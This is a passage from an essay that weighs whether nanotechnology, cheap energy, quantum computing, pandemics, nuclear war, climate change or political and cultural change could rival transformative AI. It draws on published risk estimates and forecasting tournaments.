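If the technology works as Drexler hopes, its best and worst outcomes could differ about as much as AI's. Drexler and Pamlin argued in 2013 that it could deal with pollution, climate change, water shortages and poverty by replacing the physical basis of industry. Cheap, high-quality products would then be available anywhere with power and raw materials.

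The same factories could make weapons. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about new kinds of drones and about centrifuges for enriching uranium, which are now hard to build. A country with a short lead could use it to build an overwhelming arsenal, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. If small groups could get nanofactories, they might mass-produce weapons too. Drexler suggested designing the machines to make only a limited range of products, but someone would have to enforce this everywhere.

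"Grey goo", in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed the living world, is the most famous danger but probably one of the less urgent ones. Drexler says it couldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to design such machines deliberately. Open Philanthropy was very unsure whether anyone could. Snodin thought the technology might also reduce risk, if states replaced nuclear and biological weapons with new ones less likely to destroy humanity, but he could not tell whether it would be good or bad overall.

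These extremes come mostly from reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) argues that older, speculative papers dominate the literature and take too little account of practical limits. The range could narrow a lot once engineers know which products such a factory can make and at what cost.

The timing is also hard to predict, because experts disagree about the route, which makes it impossible to list the remaining obstacles, and there are no intermediate products whose prices or sales could show a trend. Still, the people Open Philanthropy spoke to thought anyone watching the field closely would probably see dangerous capabilities coming. Snodin likewise expected many years of visible work first. If they are right, the absence of a large industry in 2026 is good evidence against a nanofactory by 2036.

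### Fusion and solar power

In energy, by contrast, solar power is already becoming cheap and spreading quickly. Solar panels cost about 90% less in 2020 than in 2010, and by 2025 the cheapest sold for around 10 cents per watt. Their price has fallen by roughly 20% or more each time the total ever made has doubled. According to the research group Ember, solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, nearly double its share in 2021.

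Energy can stay expensive even when solar panels are cheap. The panels are now a small part of the cost of a solar farm, which also needs land, frames, wiring, workers and a grid connection. Power at night and in winter needs batteries or another source, though batteries are getting cheaper too. Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that people use directly. The rest is mostly fuel for vehicles, heating and factories, and replacing the equipment that burns it takes decades. Solar power could well become the world's largest source of electricity in the 2030s and still leave the total energy bill within the range of the past 50 years.

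Fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, could run day and night. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers at a pellet of hydrogen, delivering 2.05 megajoules to the target and releasing 3.15. By 2025 it had released 8.6 megajoules in a single shot. But the lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility is very far from being able to supply power.

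Most other projects hold the hot gas with magnets. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, plans to begin research in 2034 and to start using the fuel a power station would use in 2039. Private companies promise to be much faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems said in early 2026 that its test reactor would start in 2027, and it plans a power station in Virginia for the early 2030s. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. Even if one company succeeds on time, a single power station in the early 2030s couldn't change the world's energy supply much by 2036.

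Fusion power might not be cheap either. Its fuel would cost very little, but fuel for today's nuclear plants is also fairly cheap, and their power is expensive because the plants are expensive to build. A fusion plant would still need a complicated reactor and, in most designs, steam turbines to turn the heat into electricity.

### What would nearly free energy be worth?

The economist Charles Hulten published a simple rule in 1978 for estimating how much an economy gains when one part of it becomes more productive. To a first approximation,

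percentage gain in output = the sector's share of the economy × its percentage gain in productivity

Here, the share is the sector's total sales divided by national income. The reasoning is that a 1% improvement in energy production lets society produce the same energy with 1% fewer resources. If energy sales equal 7% of national income, this frees resources worth 0.07% of national income for other uses.

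A doubling is too large to put directly into the formula, so we treat it as about 70 improvements of 1% each. If energy's share stays at 7%, these add up to a gain of about 5% (2^0.07 ≈ 1.05). If labour accounts for half of output, doubling the work each worker can do raises output by about 41% (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41).

The difference between labour and energy is greater for larger increases in income. Labour would have to become 900 times as productive to raise income thirtyfold, as has happened since industrialisation. Energy would have to become about 10²¹ times as productive, which no technology could achieve. This is a strong reason to expect more from machines that can do human work than from machines that only supply power. AI could also speed up later growth by doing research, which cheap electricity can't do.

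The calculation assumes constant shares, but very large improvements will change them. If energy became almost free and people didn't use much more of it, its share would shrink towards zero, and the total gain could never exceed the value of the resources freed, about 7.5% (1/0.93). If people found so many new uses that energy's share grew, each further improvement would be worth more than the last. The calculation also fails for large losses. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that accounting for changing shares roughly tripled the estimated damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

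Energy may matter more than its share of spending suggests. We spend little on it partly because it is already plentiful, much as we spend little on drinking water. A country that lost half of its energy would lose far more than a few per cent of its output. Coal was central to industrialisation, and energy use is one of Muehlhauser's six measures. He quotes the energy historian Vaclav Smil, who calls energy "the only universal currency".

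Very cheap energy could make a real difference by making new uses affordable, such as farming deserts with desalinated seawater. Removing the salt from a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, and growing a tonne of wheat in a dry place can take 1,000 cubic metres of water. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy to desalinate that water costs $175, not far below the price of the wheat. At half a cent, it costs $17.50. Very cheap energy could also make it affordable to remove carbon dioxide from the air or turn it into fuel.

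Iceland gives a rough idea of how much cheap energy might change an economy. It has cheap, clean electricity from rivers and volcanic heat, and generates nearly 14 times the world average per person. Most of it goes to aluminium smelters. Icelanders are rich, but no richer than people in several countries with expensive power. One small country can't show what would happen if the whole world had such energy, and even Icelandic power is far from free. Still, Iceland's example suggests that an economy with plentiful electricity soon runs short of something else, such as workers or ideas.

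Cheap energy would have mostly good effects. Air pollution and carbon emissions would fall, and poor countries could develop more easily. Countries that depend on oil exports might become unstable, and people might use the extra power to mine and clear land faster, but these harms would be much less severe than the worst outcomes of AI.

### Quantum computing

Quantum computers might make great progress by 2036 and still change only a few fields. Their quantum states can combine many possibilities, but reading them out gives only one result, so they help only when an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for simulating molecules and for factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. For a general search the gain is smaller, about a million steps instead of a trillion, and many everyday calculations would gain nothing. In late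 2024 Google overcame a major obstacle by showing that adding more physical parts to its error correction could make errors rarer, so a useful machine within ten years is plausible. It might lead to better catalysts, batteries and drugs, but people would still have to test and manufacture them. Broken encryption is the main danger and a serious one, but new codes designed to resist quantum computers already exist.

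### Scores on the four conditions

These rough scores use the same definitions as those for enhanced and copied minds, and again leave out any help from AI.

| Development | Likelihood | Timing | Size | Spread of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower ageing | About 2% | Decades after a treatment exists | As large for health, much smaller for wealth | Moderate, mostly good |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | About 1% | Unknown, perhaps next century | Possibly as large as AI's | About as wide as AI's |
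| Very cheap energy | Well below 1%, though cheaper solar power is nearly certain | 2040s or later | Probably too small | Narrow, mostly good |
| Quantum computing | Well below 1%, though a useful machine is plausible | 2030s for the first uses | Too small | Narrow |

The figure for ageing is the most debatable, because it depends on what counts as being able to slow ageing. If rapamycin turned out to slow human ageing by half, we would have had that ability for decades without knowing it. The mouse results make an effect that large unlikely, and reprogramming has only just reached its first patients. Karnofsky put the chance of a single very effective cancer drug by 2036 at 5% or less, and a treatment that slowed ageing by half would be much harder to develop.

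Atomically precise manufacturing comes closest to AI in size and spread, but it is unlikely partly because little effort has gone into it. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is a small fraction of what Altos Labs raised at its start. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* treats low investment as a reason the problem is less urgent, but investment can change quickly. A government programme on the scale of the Moon landing would justify a higher estimate of the technology's odds, though it would have less than ten years to progress from making patterns of 18 atoms to building factories that can build other factories.

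## Are pandemics, nuclear war and climate change comparable?

Karnofsky doubted that most other possible developments were much more likely than transformative AI, but he made an exception for pandemics. Infectious diseases, nuclear weapons and a warming climate already exist, so they could do great harm within 20 years without any breakthrough. But most epidemics and wars change the world far less than industrialisation did, so the comparison with AI depends on how likely the worst ones are and whether the survivors would recover.

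### Toby Ord's table

Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He judged the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a permanent dystopia, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
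|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 |
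| **All hazards together** | **1 in 6** |

Ord asked readers not to treat these numbers as objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and said each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the table, calls even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that Ord never said exactly which AI disasters his 1 in 10 covers.

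Taken literally, Ord's margin puts the risk from AI between about 3% and 30% and the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%, so pandemics could be the greater danger. The risks from nuclear war and climate change would each be at most 0.3%, a tenth of the lowest figure for AI.

The true margin may be much wider. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by a data scientist, cites a 2022 estimate that the risk from asteroids is about 1 in 300 million per century, based on the record of impacts on the Moon. That is 300 times lower than Ord's estimate, even though asteroids are the hazard with the best physical evidence. Part of the gap may be because Ord counted more than extinction. The article recommends using his numbers as a ranking.

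Ord reviewed the table in a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new figures, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw many changes in the risks from pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

### A tournament on the end of the world

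Ord's numbers are one man's judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams drawn from their own group, and later with members of the other group.

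The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so they gave prizes for persuasive arguments and rewarded the participants who best predicted what the others would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against its dangers, treats the resulting forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophes, but warns that they could be wrong.

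In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in population below 5,000. The table shows the median probabilities by 2100. "Specialists" are experts on the hazard in that row, except in the last row, which covers all the fields together.

| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
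|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, while the specialists thought AI was the more likely cause. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but gave it much lower odds than Ord did.

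Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, did not materially change either side's views. The two sides disagreed most about events that have never happened. Their estimates of catastrophe from natural pathogens, which have a long history, were almost equal, but their estimates of extinction from engineered pathogens differed by a factor of 100.

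There are reasons to distrust both groups. Only seven biology specialists and 13 nuclear specialists gave the estimates in their columns. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common. A superforecaster quoted in *The Extinction Tournament* reported meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and said many colleagues regarded recent progress in AI as hype.

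That progress has since been faster than either group expected. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored the first 38 questions to resolve, found no link between people's accuracy so far and their views of the long-run dangers, so the early results don't help us decide which column of the table to believe.

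They do suggest that the superforecasters' AI figures are out of date. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reported that superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Nothing comparable has made natural pandemics look more dangerous than they did in 2022.

### Newer comparisons

Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting team with a strong record, used a much lower threshold. In October 2024, its members estimated the chance that each hazard would kill more than a million people in a single year during the next decade.

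| Hazard | Probability within ten years |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
| AI | 10% |
| Climate change | 2.5% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |

One event could count in several rows, and the individual answers for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. At this scale, pandemics are clearly more likely than an AI disaster. Four pandemics have killed more than a million people each in the past century. That rate alone implies a chance of about one in three per decade, which the forecasters lowered because medicine has improved. But a million people are about 0.012% of humanity. Muehlhauser would begin to worry about lasting damage at a loss of 15%, which is more than 1,000 times as large.

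The most recent figures come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of an expert panel in May and June 2026. Assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. AI's share fell to roughly 30% if it remained only a capable assistant. So these experts would consider the older hazards a larger danger than AI if AI progress is slow, but a smaller one if it is fast. The survey didn't separate pandemics from nuclear war.

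### From disaster to permanent loss

A disaster can kill a billion people without ending humanity's prospects. If a plague killed 90% of people, about 800 million would remain, roughly the world's population in the middle of the 18th century. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to today's level in about 230 years. The survivors would inherit libraries, tools and crops that nobody had in 1750, but they might face a damaged climate and would lack the coal and oil that earlier generations found near the surface.

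The tournament's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would become extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives these shares:

| Hazard | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.2% | 1% |

Ratios of medians are crude, and these exclude permanent collapses that leave survivors. Still, the pattern makes sense. A nuclear war would spare many remote places, and a natural disease tends to miss isolated islands and forest peoples. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants rated AI highest because it could hunt down survivors. AI could also cause a permanent loss without killing anyone, if a small group used it to keep power for good.

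The specialists thought that a third of engineered-pathogen catastrophes would end in extinction, a higher share than for AI, while the superforecasters thought almost none would. There were only seven specialists, so one or two of them could have shifted their figure a great deal.

### Engineered pandemics

Many people who study these risks think engineered pandemics come closest to being as dangerous as AI. Ord considered them over 300 times as likely as natural pandemics to destroy humanity's potential. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and they gain no advantage from killing as many people as possible, but a person who set out to do harm could try to make a disease that does both. A disease also spreads by itself, so a small group could in principle do damage that would otherwise take an arsenal.

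The number of people with the skills to cause a pandemic is also growing. Techniques that once required a leading laboratory become routine within years. Hardly anyone wants to cause a pandemic, but Ord argued that as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will.

A pandemic could also start with a laboratory accident. Ord was especially concerned about research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, because the record of laboratory escapes is worse than most people realise. He said credible investigations were about evenly split on whether Covid came from a laboratory. By his count, Covid killed more than 25 million people, about 0.3% of humanity.

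Sceptics doubt that anyone would choose a contagious pathogen as a weapon. It can't be aimed, it may come back to harm the country or group that released it, and a state that wants to kill its enemies has easier ways. No known biological attack has killed 100,000 people. Forecasters in the tournament also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a pathogen deadly and contagious enough.

The specialists' forecasts are hard to reconcile. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, but their median estimate of the chance of an engineered pathogen killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 was 3%. Williams suggests that the specialists may have been thinking of routes to such a catastrophe that the narrower questions didn't cover, or may not have connected the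 two sets of answers. In either case, the 3% estimate needs more support.

Defences have improved too. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected them to take at least two. Sequencing all the genetic material in waste water could reveal an unknown disease before doctors notice it, and cleaner indoor air would slow almost any airborne disease. Neither method requires knowing the pathogen in advance. But Ord found that spending on preparation after Covid was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

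### Mirror life

Mirror life, a stranger biological danger, came to wide attention in December 2024. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism, most likely a bacterium, would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

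In the journal *Science*, 38 researchers, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, argued that nobody should make them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacteria might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria might settle permanently in soil and water, whereas an ordinary epidemic runs out of people to infect. The researchers thought that making a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away and would take a great deal of money and skill.

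Much of this is inference from ordinary biology. Mirror bacteria might struggle to find food they could digest, and nobody can safely test how well immune systems would cope. The case for not making living mirror cells is still strong, because the world would give up very little. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

Most decisions since then have been recommendations. In 2025 a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, though its call has no legal force. Scientists have since discussed where research should stop, because some tools for making mirror molecules would also be steps towards a mirror cell.

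Mirror life could be as destructive as almost anything AI might do. But it is a weak rival to AI within Karnofsky's window, because ten years from the warning is already the end of 2034, and most of the people able to build it have said they don't want to.

### How likely is nuclear war?

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, a period of almost exactly 20 years. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. They thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but spread the risk fairly evenly across that war and conflicts in Korea or between China and the United States, India and Pakistan, or Israel and Iran. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan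 by 2030, which would roughly double the danger.

These numbers are hard to check against history. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which gives a rate of zero, or one or two events in about 80 years if a forecaster counts Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Other forecasters add up near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guess how close each came to war. One team in the 2022 tournament noted that such choices can change the answer tenfold. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None came, which could mean that the experts were too pessimistic or that the world was lucky.

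The two surveys also show how inconsistent estimates of small probabilities are. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill over 10% of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. In 2024 a different group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. The smaller death toll should be far more likely, and the five extra years in the 2022 forecast can't explain the difference.

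### The dispute over nuclear winter

A full-scale nuclear war would probably kill hundreds of millions of people through the explosions alone. Whether billions died would depend mainly on smoke. Burning cities could send soot so high that rain couldn't wash it out, and it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people.

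Other scientists think far less soot would rise that high. In 2018, a group at the Los Alamos laboratory modelled the fires from a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found no severe winter. The severity depends on how many cities burn, how much fuel is in them and the season. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives this dispute as a major reason why forecasters disagreed about extinction. Some forecasters also distrusted the winter models because many of the researchers had campaigned for arms control, though they admitted that alarming results might have led the researchers to campaign.

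Even under the grim estimate, about 3 billion people would survive, many of them in the southern hemisphere. Ord kept his figure for nuclear war low because he knew of no scientific account of how present arsenals could cause extinction, and no solid account of how they could permanently end civilisation. He added that this might change if the arsenals grew.

### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had held Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better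 agreement that included China, and by August there was no dialogue.

At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman said US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which is welcome but does not limit any weapons.

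Ord foresaw the treaty's end and thought stockpiles would most likely grow as a result. He also noted that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had withdrawn from the field. Larger arsenals don't necessarily make war more likely, but they would make the worst possible war worse. The forecasts from 2022 and 2024 were all made before the treaty expired.

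### Why the climate's worst cases look less likely

Most of the existential risk from climate change lies in unlikely extremes, and two sets of findings have made those extremes look less likely. The first concerns emissions, for which climate scientists used four standard paths for the century. Many of the worst predictions assumed the highest path, RCP 8.5, but Ord reported in 2024 that the world was heading somewhere between the lowest two.

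The second concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming, but water vapour, clouds and other feedbacks add an uncertain amount. For 40 years the likely range was 1.5–4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that the true figure was higher. The UN's climate panel has now narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and estimates a 95% chance that sensitivity is below 5°C.

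The two changes reinforce each other, because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming:

eventual warming ≈ sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)

The pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide was about 280 parts per million. On the highest path it would reach about 940 by 2100, or 1.74 doublings, so a sensitivity of 4.5°C per doubling would mean 7.8°C of warming. On the second-lowest path it would reach about 540, or 0.95 doublings. Sensitivity now has only a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, and even 5°C would mean about 4.7°C of warming on this path. Other gases would add some warming, and concentrations could keep rising after 2100.

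The narrower range also makes the mildest outcomes less likely, and warming of 4.7°C would be a disaster for many countries. But nobody has a convincing account of how such warming would cause extinction. It would also happen over many decades, so people would have time to move, adapt and cut emissions, and the extreme cases fall well outside a 20-year window.

### Harm without a comparable upside

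Nuclear war and pandemics are comparable to AI if we consider only the risk of disaster. If each risk in the tournament were constant until 2100, the chance of losing more than 10% of humanity in any 20-year period would be 1–2% from nuclear weapons, 0.5–3% from AI and 0.2–0.8% from engineered pathogens. The lower figure in each range comes from superforecasters and the higher from specialists. The ranges overlap, which suggests that AI is not the only near-term danger on this scale.

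Karnofsky's 10% estimate, though, was for transformative AI of any kind, good or bad. None of these hazards has close to a 10% chance of killing that many people within 20 years. They also can only do harm, whereas AI could end most disease and poverty, so its range of possible outcomes is wider.

The hazards could be said to have an upside if they were defined more broadly. The biology that could produce a deadly pathogen also produces vaccines, fossil fuels brought wealth as well as warming, and some people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. Of these, only biology might bring future gains close to AI's, and the development to compare with AI would then be the mastery of biology as a whole, with pandemics as its worst case. That is a more serious candidate than pandemics alone, but human biology is unlikely to be transformed by 2036.

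Someone who wants to prevent catastrophe can reply that AI's possible benefits are irrelevant to the comparison. A plague that kills everyone is no less terrible because it has no possible benefits, and a large upside doesn't make a technology more dangerous. Karnofsky also made his remark in an essay about the risks of AI. On this view, the test should compare only the probability and size of the losses.

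This is a good reply, and it justifies comparing engineered pandemics and nuclear war with AI even though they fail the test as Karnofsky worded it. But the risks aren't equal on every measure. The superforecasters' estimates make nuclear weapons a greater worry than AI in terms of deaths. Both groups' estimates make AI the greater worry in terms of extinction, although the specialists' figure for engineered pathogens is within a factor of three of their figure for AI.

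AI's benefits can still matter to someone who cares only about risk, because they give companies and governments strong reasons to keep developing it despite the danger. Hardly anyone stands to gain from a nuclear war. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that six modest policies, including a secure crisis line between all nuclear-armed states, would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

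## Could political or cultural change match AI without a new technology?

The six policies that might halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe require no new technology, only agreement among governments. The changes in the last group on Karnofsky's list also need no new technology: social science good enough to redesign institutions, shifts in power between states, and shifts in values.

Korea is probably the best evidence that politics can matter as much as technology. When the country split in 1945, both halves had the same culture and access to much the same technology. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per person in the South is now about 30 times the North's. World income has risen by roughly the same factor since industrialisation.

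But the South grew rich largely by adopting technology that already existed. If better government raised every country to American levels of income, the world average would rise only three- or fourfold. That would be a wonderful gain, but far smaller than the change since 1800. The case for political and cultural change is stronger for things that income doesn't measure, such as whether people are free.

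### Did slavery have to end?

Slavery was normal for most of recorded history, and now no country allows it. Before the 18th century, critics attacked particular practices, but no organised movement tried to end slavery everywhere. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for instance, disputed the Spanish crown's right to enslave the Native Americans it had conquered.

The historian Christopher Brown, whose research MacAskill drew on in *What We Owe the Future*, told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely". If it was instead bound to follow industrialisation, it was just one more effect of the industrial revolution.

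The best-known argument on the other side is Eric Williams's in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that profits from slavery helped to finance British industry and that industrialists turned against slavery once it no longer served them. Economic historians later checked the figures, and most specialists now reject the simplest version of this argument. Slavery was less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados, but it was still flourishing in many others when Britain ended it. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had become unprofitable.

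Brown gave no weight to the argument that people become more humane as they grow richer and better educated. The richest European nations of the 18th century were deeply committed to slavery, and those of the late 19th century built colonial empires, partly on the pretext of ending slavery in Africa.

Brown is most surprised that a movement against slavery began at all. *Moral Capital*, a Revolution 250 Podcast summary of Brown's thesis, traces the movement to the American Revolution, which led people on both sides of the Atlantic to argue about power and justice. Opposing slavery gave Britons a way to recover their moral standing. Once each generation was arguing about slavery, laws against it became far more likely.

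Brown doubts that industry alone would have ended slavery. Machines might eventually have made forced labour less useful, but owners also used slaves as soldiers, officials and servants, and sexually abused them. Countries also did not all abolish slavery independently. Muehlhauser found that Britain, and later other European states, pressed abolition on much of the world.

Brown accepts that neither side can prove its case. There is good evidence that slavery could have lasted into the 20th century, but weaker evidence that it would still be legal today. Abolition matters much more if it prevented slavery from lasting indefinitely than if it ended slavery a century early.

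### Religions that lasted

Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer than any government, and more than half of the world's people now belong to one or the other. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that there were about 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by around 40% a decade. At that rate there were 34 million by 350 but only 2,000 after the first 20 years, so someone looking for transformative developments in a 20-year window would have missed Christianity.

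Even someone who foresaw Christianity's growth could not have foreseen its effects. The first antislavery movements appealed to the Gospel, and Brown concedes that Christianity may have made them more likely in the very long run. Before those movements, though, churches had owned slaves and theologians had defended slavery for well over a thousand years. So a religion can have enormous, lasting influence even if its founders have little control over what that influence is.

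### How totalitarian rule ends

Some political changes might last because nobody can undo them. Totalitarian governments, which enforce complete obedience, killed over 100 million people in the 20th century, according to *Stable totalitarianism*. The main ones did not last long. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether future ones might.

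Nazi Germany fell because it started a war and lost. Stalin and Mao were more cautious abroad and ruled until they died, but their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Gorbachev's reforms grew beyond his control, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. Caplan denied that economic failure had forced these leaders to reform, noting that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

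Caplan thought new leaders softened mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be strong enough to remove it at little risk.

Internal dissent was a weaker limit. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid. Hanson (2021) explains in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that rebels have to coordinate, so a government can protect itself by stopping people from discussing rebellion. It can control schools and news, plant spies, and watch its own officials even more closely.

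New technology could weaken the remaining limits. Drugs against ageing would delay the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and Caplan considered this more dangerous than better surveillance of the public. But he worried most about world government, because the rulers of a totalitarian world state would have no freer neighbours to envy or fear and could safely let it stagnate.

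Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a state will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease, and 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government. Spread evenly over 1,000 years, the 5% is about 0.1% per 20 years. The chance for the years to 2036 should be lower still, because Caplan thought world government improbable in the near future.

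North Korea is evidence against this theory. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice without relaxing its control, and the country has stayed isolated and poor. Its nuclear weapons now make removing the regime very dangerous. Totalitarian rule may therefore be able to last in one country without a world government, though that would fall far short of transforming the world.

World government could also turn out well, for example by ending wars between states. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic one might protect people from tyranny better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but people would have nowhere to turn if it later became totalitarian. He thought a permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction, so the range of outcomes from world government is about as wide as AI's.

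### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Falling birth rates are a social change already happening almost everywhere. In 131 of the 237 countries and areas the United Nations tracks, women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population steady. About 68% of people live in these places, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026).

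The world's population is about 8.3 billion and still growing, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). The UN expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *UN-Schätzung* (2026). In a new paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick predict a peak of only 9 billion, in 2056. They estimate that the world's birth rate may fall below replacement in 2026, and they found no country where the decline had clearly stopped, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

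The economist Charles Jones worked out what a shrinking population could do to living standards. In Jones (2022), *The End of Economic Growth?*, people produce ideas as well as goods, and income per person depends on the stock of ideas:

growth rate of ideas = α × *N*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *N* is the number of people and *A* is the stock of ideas. The constant α sets the overall pace, and λ measures how much each extra person adds. If β is zero, new ideas never get harder to find, and a constant population keeps growing richer at a steady rate. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder, so steady growth needs a growing population.

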